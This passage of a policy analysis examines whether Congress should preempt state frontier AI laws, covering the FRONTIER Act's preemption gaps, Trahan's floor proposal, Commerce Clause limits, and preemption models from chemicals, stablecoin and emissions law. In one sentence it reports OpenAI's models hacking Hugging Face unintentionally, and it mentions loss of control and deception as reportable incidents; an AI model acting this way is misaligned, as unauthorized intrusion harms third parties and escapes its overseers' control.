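The ban on state rules also covers more companies than the federal duties do, and the bill sets no date for ending this mismatch. The federal duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The ban, in section 9(b), protects every AI developer, and its three subjects concern any "AI model". If somebody stole a biology model that a small company had trained with far less computing power, the federal government would not require the company to report the theft, and a state could not require it through a rule aimed at AI developers.

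A court might narrow the ban because the heading of each subject includes the word "frontier", but the definitions beneath the headings have no such limit. The under secretary could not close the gap by regulation, because the bill allows the computing threshold to be raised but not lowered. The gap will grow if companies learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

The incidents that states could not require developers to report also differ from those the federal duty covers. States could not require reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation" or of other events that suggest a model could cause catastrophic harm. The federal duty covers stolen model weights, loss of control, certain deception and actual catastrophic harm. If a developer's safeguard against helping with biological weapons failed for a week and nobody exploited it, the developer might not have to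 tell anyone. The June draft would have required a report, because it counted the failure of a safety measure as an incident.

Nash would call both examples regulatory-preemptive mismatches. They look accidental, since the sponsors' summary describes the preemption as matching the subjects the bill regulates.

### Trahan's proposed floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline that would change Section 9(b) to "floor preemption", which would preempt only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also require companies to report more kinds of incident and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models.

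Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. A federal floor would not provide that uniformity, because any state might still hold a company to a stricter law.

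The floor's effect on the March incident depends on details that Trahan has yet to publish. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents stays at 72 hours, it would displace California's weaker 15-day deadline. Utah faces a similar problem because Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, whose last version also gave companies 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). New York and Illinois also have 72-hour deadlines. Their rules would survive if the floor displaces only weaker laws, as Politico describes it, but perhaps not if a state law must be stricter to survive.

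Courts would also have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. New York allows a larger fine than the July bill for a repeated one-day violation, but the federal fine could grow much larger if a violation continued for weeks. Until the federal channel opens, New York's working system protects the public more than a federal duty nobody can perform, but a judge who compared only the written deadlines would find no difference.

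For the duty to report the March incident, the proposals fall into these cells:

| | States may make their own rules | States may not |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal rule exists** | **Floor:** Trahan's outline, once reporting begins | **Ceiling:** June draft until its sunset, and FRONTIER Act, both once the channel opens |
| **No federal rule** | **State-only regulation:** current law; the Senate moratorium for states that refused the money; June draft after its sunset | **Regulatory vacuum:** the House moratorium; the White House framework; June draft and FRONTIER Act before the channel opens |

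The defense bill has no place in the table because it never had a settled text.

### Prospects after the election

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A vote this month on the July text now looks unlikely because one of its two main sponsors is rewriting its most disputed section.

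Democrats will control the next House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a bill setting a floor in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. The president could then veto the bill, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

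Trump might sign a ceiling with light duties, but the new House is unlikely to pass it. In 2027, therefore, state laws will most likely remain in force and Congress will enact neither version. This could change if a serious incident made both parties more willing to compromise. Democratic leaders may prefer a bill of their own to Trahan's. Axios predicted in June that a party framework would probably become the main bill if Democrats won the House.

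The technology industry's best hope of getting a single standard is to accept stronger federal duties in exchange. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow, so the estimate is weak evidence of what companies now spend on complying with different state laws. The group's president, Matt Schruers, said at the December 1 panel that what matters is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own.

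## Should states act on advanced AI before Congress does?

Keith reports that none of the three speakers at the December 1 panel predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Without state laws, then, there would probably be almost no law on frontier models in 2027. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, a reply to Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, accuses them of comparing state laws with a coherent federal system that doesn't exist. Supporters of preemption can answer that a bad rule may be worse than none, and that one state's rule on AI models can affect people everywhere, most of whom had no vote on it.

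### One product and fifty legislatures

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI is almost always interstate commerce and therefore a federal matter. A developer trains a model once and offers it nationwide. If one state regulates the model itself, the developer may keep it off the market everywhere to avoid breaking that state's law. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* adds that large states such as California could end up regulating AI for the whole country.

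This is a real problem, and Nash accepted that a state law may do the country more harm than good. But state laws can also benefit other states. California's legislators will undervalue a safety rule that would prevent a disaster in Ohio, so states will pass too few such laws. That is a good reason for a federal rule, but not for barring state rules until one exists.

A state law's reach also depends on what it requires. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of people, with only one legislator voting against the ban. xAI sued in July, days before the law took effect. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend it, partly because the company had waited so long, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). By then xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota (Ticong,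 *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, 2026).

A developer can switch off a feature in one state, but it can't practically train a separate model for each state. If Minnesota told companies what to leave out of a model's training data, it would in effect be deciding for every state. The three states' frontier laws avoid this problem because they require plans, reports and audits, not particular changes to a model.

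Companies also complain about the cost of following many laws at once. Cato says this cost hurts small companies most, and that even state programs meant to help companies test new products would require them to seek approval in state after state. At the panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) cited online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so.

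The figures used to argue that conflicting state AI laws burden small companies are weak. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Tanenblatt, 2026) cites PerceptIn, a self-driving company that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and spent more than $344,000 per project. But self-driving companies face road-vehicle rules that don't apply to chatbot developers. Crenshaw reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state AI laws, but that figure doesn't measure the costs themselves. Most of the duties in the frontier laws apply only to large companies.

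States can also reduce the differences among their laws on their own. Domenic Powell, a lawyer writing in The Regulatory Review, thinks critics overstate the chaos these differences cause. State bank regulators already share data and examine companies jointly, attorneys general often sue together, and the Uniform Law Commission drafts model laws for states to copy.

Powell was replying to Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University. In The Regulatory Review's *One In, Fifty Out* (2025), Pierce predicted that inconsistent state rules would "severely impair" the use of AI. But he wanted the federal government to replace them with reasonable rules of its own, and wrote that it "cannot preempt state action by doing nothing." His argument supports a national standard, but not a moratorium without one.

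### What the pork case means for AI laws

The dormant Commerce Clause limits state burdens on interstate trade, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the clause much less likely to help a company that objects to one state's influence over the rest.

In 2018, California voters banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. The ban applied wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost, and the industry estimated that production costs would rise by 9.2%.

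All nine justices rejected the producers' main theory, that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. The producers also argued that the burden on trade clearly outweighed the benefits to California. They lost this argument five to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh costs to farmers against voters' moral views. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could make that comparison, but said the producers had not alleged a large enough burden.

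The justices also discussed California's size, which worries the Reason Foundation. Gorsuch wrote that producers could comply, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that few could afford to leave such a large market. In the opinion, reprinted in edited form in Barnett and Blackman's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), Gorsuch replied that accepting this objection would give small states more power to regulate than large ones. He told producers who wanted a national rule to ask Congress for it.

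State frontier AI laws look fairly safe from dormant Commerce Clause challenges after *Ross*. They apply equally to local and outside companies, and California's can hardly be protectionist when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. Publishing a safety plan is also a small burden compared with rebuilding a pig farm to comply with the law challenged in *Ross*. Even the Cato Institute, in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, accepts that *Ross* narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause and proposes a different constitutional argument.

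Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that courts used to be more suspicious of state internet laws because websites could not tell where their visitors were, but now they usually can. The essay relies partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld age checks on pornography sites. That decision supports the point only indirectly because it was a free-speech case, but xAI's change to Grok in Minnesota is a practical example of the same point.

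Some challenges could still succeed. Six justices in *Ross* were willing to weigh burdens against benefits in at least some cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) notes that the Court did not decide what happens when two states impose conflicting requirements. If Illinois required a company to publish a test result that New York required it to keep secret, a court might well intervene.

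A state also takes a legal risk if it regulates business that happens entirely elsewhere. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), written from the industry's side, cites a 2025 decision in which the Eighth Circuit stopped Minnesota from controlling the prices of drugs sold outside the state. By this reasoning, a state's rules are more likely to survive a court challenge if they cover models its residents can use than if they cover what a company in another state does with a model it has never released.

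Exceptions in a state law can expose it to legal challenges too. Feed Strategy reports that in 2026 a judge let a new challenge to California's pork law proceed because a pork company had plausibly alleged that an exception for slaughterhouses treated businesses unequally. New York's frontier law exempts research at the state's own colleges, which could prompt a similar complaint, although colleges doing research don't really compete with OpenAI.

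### Do states know enough to regulate AI?

Few states probably employ people who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. The federal government has a testing center that can do this, and it can also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers.

Federal agencies may lack expertise too. Alan Butler of EPIC questioned at the panel whether existing agencies had enough expertise and coordination to oversee AI, and Pierce noted that agencies had lost many of the staff they would need to write rules. The state laws also require relatively little of officials, since companies set their own safety limits and Illinois leaves the checking to outside auditors. This makes the laws easier to administer but weaker, because an official who can't evaluate a safety plan may not notice that it is bad.

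Another objection is that early rules may become hard to change. The Reason Foundation argues that laws based on wrong guesses will push AI in the wrong direction, and that nobody will know what the country missed. The International Center for Law & Economics also argues for waiting, because regulators who act later will know more. Bullock, who opposes a broad moratorium, concedes that premature regulation can lock in a bad approach.

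Colorado's AI act is the obvious test, and it offers states some comfort because legislators replaced it before it took effect. Still, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) notes that this took them two years and three sessions. Replacing it might have been harder once companies had built compliance departments around it. Governor Jared Polis even supported the ten-year federal moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Bullock reasonably concludes that a burdensome state law strengthens the case for preempting that kind of law.

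Federal laws also become hard to change. Congress wrote Section 230 before social media existed and has seldom changed it since. And regulators learn from waiting only if someone collects information in the meantime. Incident reports are one way to collect it, so the argument for waiting is weaker against reporting rules than against rules on how companies build models.

### The $600 billion estimate

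CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would bring the federal budget a $600 billion gain through 2035, the largest figure in the debate. Trevor Wagener, who wrote the paper, is the chief economist of CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes.

About $39 billion of this is cheaper contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He took a figure of 15% for how much AI raises workers' productivity, assumed that preemption would increase adoption by 20%, and multiplied:

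15% × 20% × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The 20% figure is an assumption, not a finding about state laws. The calculation also assumes that contractors would pass all of their savings on to the government.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this estimate has a much worse problem. Wagener started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He then counted 17.3% of the added GDP in each year as federal revenue. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI itself, so crediting the whole gain to preemption means assuming that AI would add nothing to the economy through 2035 if states could still regulate it.

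Penn Wharton estimated that AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, according to Knowledge at Wharton. CCIA's estimated tax gain from preemption is about 40% larger than the entire budget gain from AI in the study CCIA used. If preemption were responsible for a fifth of the added GDP, which would also need evidence, CCIA's tax figure would fall to about $112 billion.

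Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion. The total more than doubled because Wagener changed his assumptions about AI's effect on the economy, not because he had measured what state laws cost.

AI could be worth more than CCIA assumed. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale found little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI speeds up growth only slowly, but $216 billion more if growth is rapid. CCIA's table has $47 billion for 2030. But a bigger benefit from AI doesn't show how much of it state laws would prevent.

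CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These counts exaggerate the burden on developers. Cato notes that some state laws passed so far only order studies of AI, and Frazier and Thierer, who favor preemption, acknowledge in the Washington Examiner that not all state proposals are regulatory.

### Why states might not wait

The simplest reason for states to act is that an accident may happen before Congress does. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

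State laws on frontier AI might not prevent such an incident, since they don't let a state switch off a model. But they would give officials regular information about failures, which current federal measures don't provide.

Utah's Doug Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the panel and said they could give Congress examples to build on. Powell makes the same argument and adds that a state law shows members of Congress what their constituents want. Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned the moratorium compromise in 2025 partly to protect a Tennessee law on the use of artists' voices and likenesses.

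The argument that states can serve as policy laboratories is weaker for catastrophic risk than for most subjects. Researchers could compare data-breach laws because states had different rules and identity theft was common. The three frontier laws are nearly identical, and disasters are too rare to compare rates between states. States can learn whether companies follow their plans and what an audit costs, but probably not which law makes a catastrophe less likely.

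Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Bullock also thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI. So the two sides disagree more about what should happen in the meantime than about who should eventually regulate frontier models.

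Bullock's best argument is that blocking state laws first makes Congress less likely to write a federal framework later, because it reduces the incentive to trade federal rules for preemption. Bullock is replying to the many supporters of the 2025 moratorium who said Congress would do both in that order. Pierce's example of such a trade is the 2016 reform of the federal law on toxic chemicals, in which companies accepted stricter federal regulation in return for relief from differing state rules. If Congress had already given them that relief, they would have had much less reason to agree.

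Some groups propose a temporary ban instead. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asks Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it develops a lasting framework. An expiry date would preserve some pressure on Congress, but Congress can extend the ban, as it repeatedly did with the ban on internet access taxes. Bullock considers even three years risky, and when he wrote in November 2025, ChatGPT had been public for slightly less than three years.

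State laws could also make a federal one harder to pass. In May, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because state laws differ (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). That happened with privacy, where California's members of Congress had a state law to defend. It is therefore uncertain whether state action speeds up a federal AI law or delays it.

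### A simple comparison of costs

A short calculation shows how much. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an AI disaster with no state or federal rule, and *L* the loss it would cause. State laws reduce the chance by *d* but cost *C* a year in duplicated compliance work. Congress passes a federal rule after *T*₁ years if states are free to act, and after *T*₀ years if it has barred them. Barring states then costs more than leaving them free when:

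*T*₀ × *p* × *L* > *T*₁ × [(*p* − *d*) × *L* + *C*]

Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster would cost $200 billion and has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. In this example, state laws cut that chance by 0.05 percentage points, and the patchwork of differing laws costs $150 million a year.

| | States barred | States free |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disaster losses per year | $400 million | $300 million |
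| Cost of the patchwork per year | None | $150 million |
| Total if a federal rule takes four years either way | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Total if it takes six years with states barred, four with states free | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

If the federal rule arrives at the same time either way, barring states from acting is slightly cheaper than letting them act, because their laws prevent $100 million of expected losses a year and cost $150 million. If barring states delays the federal rule by two years, barring them is much more expensive. With these figures, it is the more expensive option whenever the delay is longer than six months.

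The formula favors the states too much in one respect, because it counts no losses after the federal rule arrives. Suppose the federal rule only keeps the yearly risk at the 0.15% that state laws had already achieved. If states were free, the fifth and sixth years would cost another $300 million each, raising the total to $2.4 billion, the same as if Congress had barred them. A delay matters only to the extent that the federal rule is better than what it replaces.

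Past cases are most useful for estimating timing. Past vacuums lasted from three months to more than eight years, so six years is plausible for *T*₀. Four years may be optimistic for *T*₁, since Congress still has no general privacy law eight years after California passed one. But no past case shows how long Congress would have taken on the same subject under the opposite policy. The theory that state laws prompt federal ones suggests that *T*₀ is longer than *T*₁, but we can only guess by how much.

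Privacy and data-breach laws show that the patchwork cost, *C*, is real, but they don't provide a reliable figure for it. For today's frontier laws, $150 million a year may be too high because so few companies have to comply, but it would be far too low if state laws slowed AI's development even slightly. In CCIA's table, AI adds $272 billion to GDP in 2030, and losing 0.1% of that would cost $272 million. The risk of slowing development is the best argument against state regulation, and it doesn't depend on the $600 billion estimate.

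The chance of a disaster, its size and the effect of state laws on it are all guesses. In the invented figures, state laws prevent a quarter of disasters, but breach-notification laws cut identity theft by only about 6%, and even that estimate is uncertain. If state frontier AI laws prevented 6% of disasters, barring them would cost more than allowing them only if it delayed a federal rule by more than about 15 months. If a disaster would cost $2 trillion instead of $200 billion, preventing a quarter of them would be worth $1 billion a year, and state laws would be worth having even if they didn't make Congress act sooner.

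With so much uncertainty, states have the best case for laws that would do little harm even if they turned out to be useless. If a fourth state copied California's definitions and asked for the same incident reports, companies would have little extra work to do. A state should have much stronger evidence before dictating how companies train their models, because a mistake would also harm users in the other 49 states.

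## How can a national law avoid leaving a gap?

A national AI law will leave a gap if it stops states from regulating something that federal law doesn't cover, or stops them before the federal duties take effect. Careful drafting has prevented such gaps in other industries. Most of these drafting methods still depend on a federal agency acting on time, so it matters who suffers when the agency is late.

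### Matching the ban to the federal duties

Bullock sets four conditions for a ban on state AI laws. Its scope should match the federal policy that comes with it, and it should cover only narrow categories of state law that Congress understands well. If Congress wants nobody to regulate a subject, it should decide that specifically, not ban state laws and promise a federal framework later. The ban should also let Congress and the states revise how they divide regulation as AI changes. Bullock thinks a two-year ban might be short enough to allow this.

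If Congress passed a law that protects AI whistleblowers and makes developers publish safety plans, it could displace the matching sections of California's SB 53, but it would have no reason to displace state laws on self-driving cars. A broad ban on state laws makes more sense where federal regulation is equally broad, as it is for medical devices.

The 2016 law on toxic chemicals matches preemption to federal decisions one chemical at a time. When the EPA restricts a chemical, or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states can no longer restrict it, but only for the hazards and uses that the EPA's decision covered. If the agency looked only at a solvent's use in dry cleaning, a state could still ban it from paint stripper. The preemption section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, also lets states demand information that federal law doesn't already require about a chemical.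 Similar wording would let states ask for the incident reports that the FRONTIER Act leaves out.

Matching can still leave a gap when an agency examines a risk and decides to do nothing. EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* explains that a finding that a chemical is safe displaces state law just as a federal restriction does. This gap is deliberate, but it at least follows a scientific review.

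Nash suggests a standard clause for accidental mismatches, stating that Congress did not intend to preempt more than it authorized the agency to regulate. The clause would help with obvious mistakes, but judges would still have to decide how broadly to describe what the agency may regulate.

### Dean Ball's trade

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has proposed federal transparency rules in exchange for a limited ban on state laws. Bullock describes the proposed federal rules as slightly stricter than the states' existing ones. Congress would preempt four categories of state law for three years: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health".

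Bullock thinks Ball's proposal strikes roughly the right balance, mainly because it defines what it would preempt. He objects to the mental health category, which he thinks Ball meant for laws on AI therapy, because it would also cover many harmless laws on local matters.

The trade seems to fit Bullock's own first condition poorly. Federal transparency rules could replace state disclosure mandates, and federal civil rights law would still cover much discrimination. But a rule that makes developers publish safety plans does nothing about landlords who use software to set rents. For three years, states could not pass laws aimed at such software, and Congress would have put nothing in place of those laws. Congress could reasonably accept this to get a deal, or because it thinks state pricing laws do more harm than good. It should then say so, as Bullock's condition on deliberate deregulation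 requires.

### Starting the ban on time

The surest way to avoid a period without regulation is to delay preemption until the federal rule takes effect. Under the chemicals law, state restrictions on a chemical remain valid until the EPA's own decision on it takes effect, so states can still act if the agency is slow.

Congress was less careful with the Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971, which displaced any state safety rule that was not identical to a federal one. No federal rules existed yet, so the act could have immediately voided the states' rules with nothing to replace them. According to Nash, the secretary of transportation prevented this by exempting all existing state laws the day after the president signed the act.

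Chemical companies reasonably objected to delaying preemption until the federal rule, because a state might ban a chemical while the EPA was still studying it, and the EPA might then find it safe. The Senate's version of the chemicals bill therefore barred new state restrictions during a federal review, which the Congressional Research Service noted could take up to several years.

The final law kept this pause but limited it. The pause lasts from when the EPA defines the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical until the agency publishes the review or its deadline passes, whichever comes first. States can keep enforcing restrictions they already have. A state that has proposed or passed a new restriction early enough is entitled to a waiver. If the EPA doesn't answer the waiver request within 110 days, the waiver takes effect ten days later.

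The EPA began reviewing 20 high-priority chemicals in December 2019 and finished none of them within the legal maximum of three and a half years. Because the pause on state restrictions had a time limit, states regained the power to restrict all 20 by mid-2023 instead of having to wait for the agency to finish.

The pause is still a small regulatory vacuum, since for two or three years a state may be unable to restrict a chemical that federal law doesn't restrict either. The arrangement also burdens companies, because once the pause ends, a state can ban a chemical and force them to change their products, and a later federal rule can then displace the ban.

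### What should happen if the agency does nothing?

Nash recommends that Congress decide in advance what will happen if an agency fails to write a rule. Congress could, for example, set a deadline and let private citizens sue if the agency misses it. Environmental groups have won such suits against the EPA. But a lawsuit can take years, and a ban on state rules may remain in force throughout.

Another method is a "regulatory hammer", a strict rule that applies automatically unless the agency writes a milder one in time. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to decide when companies could safely put hazardous waste in landfills. If the agency wrote no rules, companies could not use landfills for it, so those that wanted an exception had a reason to want the rules finished.

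A hammer could work for the heater makers in the earlier examples. Congress might give an agency a year to decide which fires they must report, and require them to report every fire within ten days if the agency misses the deadline. If this default is too severe, Congress may postpone it, or the agency may rush out a weak rule to avoid it.

Nash would also let states sue to challenge a vacuum. A state that won could force the federal government to either regulate the subject or lift its ban on state regulation. Courts have not created such a claim, so for now a state must rely on what Congress wrote.

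The 2025 law on stablecoins, known as the GENIUS Act, has an effect similar to a hammer provision, which imposes a default rule if regulators miss a deadline. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Regulators missed the act's July 18, 2026, deadline for writing detailed rules, but the delay did not postpone the law's start on January 18, 2027, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026). After that date, a company generally needs a regulator's approval to issue stablecoins in the United States. Legal 500's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Implementing Rule* (2026) notes that existing issuers get no automatic exemption.

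If regulators are late in finishing the GENIUS Act rules, companies may have to stop issuing new stablecoins, but customers are not left with an unregulated product. The OCC finished its rule in October 2026, though Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) notes that much of the other agencies' work was still at the proposal stage in early November. Applying the same method to AI would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, a far heavier burden than any current state law imposes.

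### Ending the ban

A sunset clause limits the damage from a badly drafted ban on state laws because the ban expires unless Congress votes to keep it. In 1996 Congress barred states from regulating several aspects of credit reporting, but only until January 1, 2004. Lenders wanted the ban to continue, and in December 2003 Congress made it permanent in a law that also gave consumers free annual credit reports and new protections against identity theft.

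The expiry date probably helped consumers get those protections, since lenders needed a new law, but the states lost their powers permanently. In an AI law, Congress could put an expiry date only on the ban on state laws, so that the federal duties could not lapse while the ban continued.

### Letting states run or enforce a federal standard

Congress can also set a federal standard and let states apply it. Under the GENIUS Act (*119th Congress Public Law 27*), a company that isn't an insured bank and has no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding may choose a state regulator. The state's system must be "substantially similar" to the federal one. A committee of the treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must agree unanimously that the state's system meets or exceeds the federal standards.

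If the committee refuses, it must explain why and give the state at least 180 days to fix the problem. After a second refusal, the state can appeal to a federal court. These are useful protections against a hostile committee, but any one of its three members can still block a state's system for months.

States also have to write their systems before they know exactly what the committee will require. The Treasury Department proposed its test for similarity in April 2026 and had not finalized it by early November. New York may have to revise its proposed system, which includes additional limits on how issuers hold their reserves. *Treasury Sets Plans For State Stablecoin Regime Reviews* (Keely, 2026) reports that on September 30 Treasury gave states some flexibility in meeting their own deadline.

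A company that grows beyond $10 billion must generally move to federal or joint supervision, or stop issuing new coins until it is back under the limit. A size limit like this would work poorly for advanced AI, because states are most concerned about the largest developers.

A simpler arrangement lets states enforce a federal rule without running their own system. This helps when the federal agency lacks the staff or the will to enforce the rule. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 displaces inconsistent state laws but lets state attorneys general sue under the federal rule. In 2019 New York and the FTC obtained $170 million from Google over data that YouTube had collected from children. But states can enforce only what the federal rule requires, so they would have less to enforce if the FTC weakened it.

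The chemicals law lets a state copy a federal restriction into its own law. To protect companies from paying twice, it limits the state's penalties to the federal maximum and counts state and federal fines for the same violation together.

A state can also provide for the handover to federal rules in its own law. California's SB 53 lets developers report incidents under a federal standard that the state's Office of Emergency Services has approved, even if that standard does not require reports to California. If the standard later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw its approval, and developers must report to California again.

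This leaves no gap, because the state duty still exists. But the clause does not cover safety plans, and Congress could make it irrelevant by preempting SB 53.

### How California's waivers failed

A waiver lets a state keep its own rule despite a federal ban. The best-known example comes from the federal emissions law of 1967, which gave California the right to seek permission for stricter car emission standards. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must grant a waiver unless California's decision was arbitrary, the state doesn't need its own standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions, or the standards are inconsistent with federal law.

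Congress seems to have meant the EPA to grant California's waiver requests in most cases. But in the greenhouse-gas dispute that Nash studied, the agency refused, arguing that climate change, unlike Los Angeles smog, was not unique to California. Since then, the EPA's decisions have depended largely on who was president.

| Date | Federal decision |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Under George W. Bush, the EPA refuses the waiver |
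| June 2009 | Under Barack Obama, it grants the waiver |
| January 2013 | It grants another for later models |
| September 2019 | Under Donald Trump, it withdraws the greenhouse-gas part of the 2013 waiver |
| March 2022 | Under Joe Biden, it restores that part |
| December 2024 | It approves California's plan to phase out sales of new gasoline cars by 2035 |
| June 2025 | Congress and Trump cancel the December 2024 approval |
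| February 2026 | Under Trump, the EPA repeals its own greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles |

Until 2025, each administration could reverse the previous one's decisions on California's waivers. Congress then canceled waivers using the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house cancel a recent agency rule. GAO had concluded that a California waiver was not a rule under that act, but the Senate went ahead. The cancellation is harder to undo than a refusal by the EPA, because the act bars an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule unless Congress passes a new law. California sued to overturn the cancellation.

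The EPA then repealed the federal limits. On February 12, 2026, it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) says that the agency has no authority to regulate those gases without this finding. The repeal took effect on April 20.

The EPA maintains that states still need a waiver to set their own limits, according to National Law Review. It has therefore returned to much the same position that Nash criticized in 2010, which is that it has no power to limit greenhouse gases from cars and that states may not do so without its permission.

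Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* expects this claim to end up in court. States could argue that Congress can't have meant to bar them from regulating something outside the EPA's power. The FCC lost a similar dispute over net neutrality, but it was trying to create a ban by itself, whereas Congress wrote the Clean Air Act's ban. That ban covers any state standard "relating to the control of emissions" from new cars, which probably includes greenhouse gases whether or not the EPA limits them. Nash's clause against mismatches would have given the states a much better argument.

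California's older emissions limits are still in force, so the vacuum is not yet complete. According to Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable*, 18 other states and the District of Columbia have adopted California's rules, and states using its current standards accounted for 40% of new car sales in 2022. These limits may keep carmakers from increasing emissions, but they won't force further cuts. Other states can adopt California's limits but can't write their own.

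The administration is trying to remove the older limits too. It asked Congress to cancel the waivers behind them, and a federal judge blocked the attempt in early September. *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that in late October the administration urged the D.C. Circuit to let the attempt proceed. *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the government has also sued California's air regulator. If it wins, there may be no government limit on greenhouse gases from new cars anywhere in the country.

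The states could still restore the federal limits through their lawsuit against the EPA's repeal. Massachusetts, California and others filed it on March 19, and it was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). The repeal remains in effect in the meantime. On October 5, the D.C. Circuit refused a request from a group of young people to suspend it (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*).

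For nearly two decades, California's waivers have protected the state mainly when the federal government already agreed with it. The chemicals law shows how to write a stronger waiver, with a deadline and automatic approval, but only waivers from the temporary pause are automatic. Once the EPA has made a final decision on a chemical, it "may" exempt a state but doesn't have to.

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) includes waivers among the ways Congress and the states could share authority over AI. A waiver for AI laws would be of little use unless officials could refuse it only for narrow reasons that a court could check, and it took effect if they failed to answer.

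### The trouble with a floor

A federal law that sets only a minimum standard, or floor, avoids most of these problems, because states' stricter rules still apply if the federal rule is late, weak or later repealed. Under the federal health privacy rules, for example, a conflicting state rule stays in force if it is "more stringent".

The main objection to a floor is that it may not give companies the single standard they want. Before the December 1 panel, Broadband Breakfast asked whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. A floor would override weaker state laws, and states might see less need to act if the federal rule were strong, but companies would still have to watch all fifty states for stricter laws.

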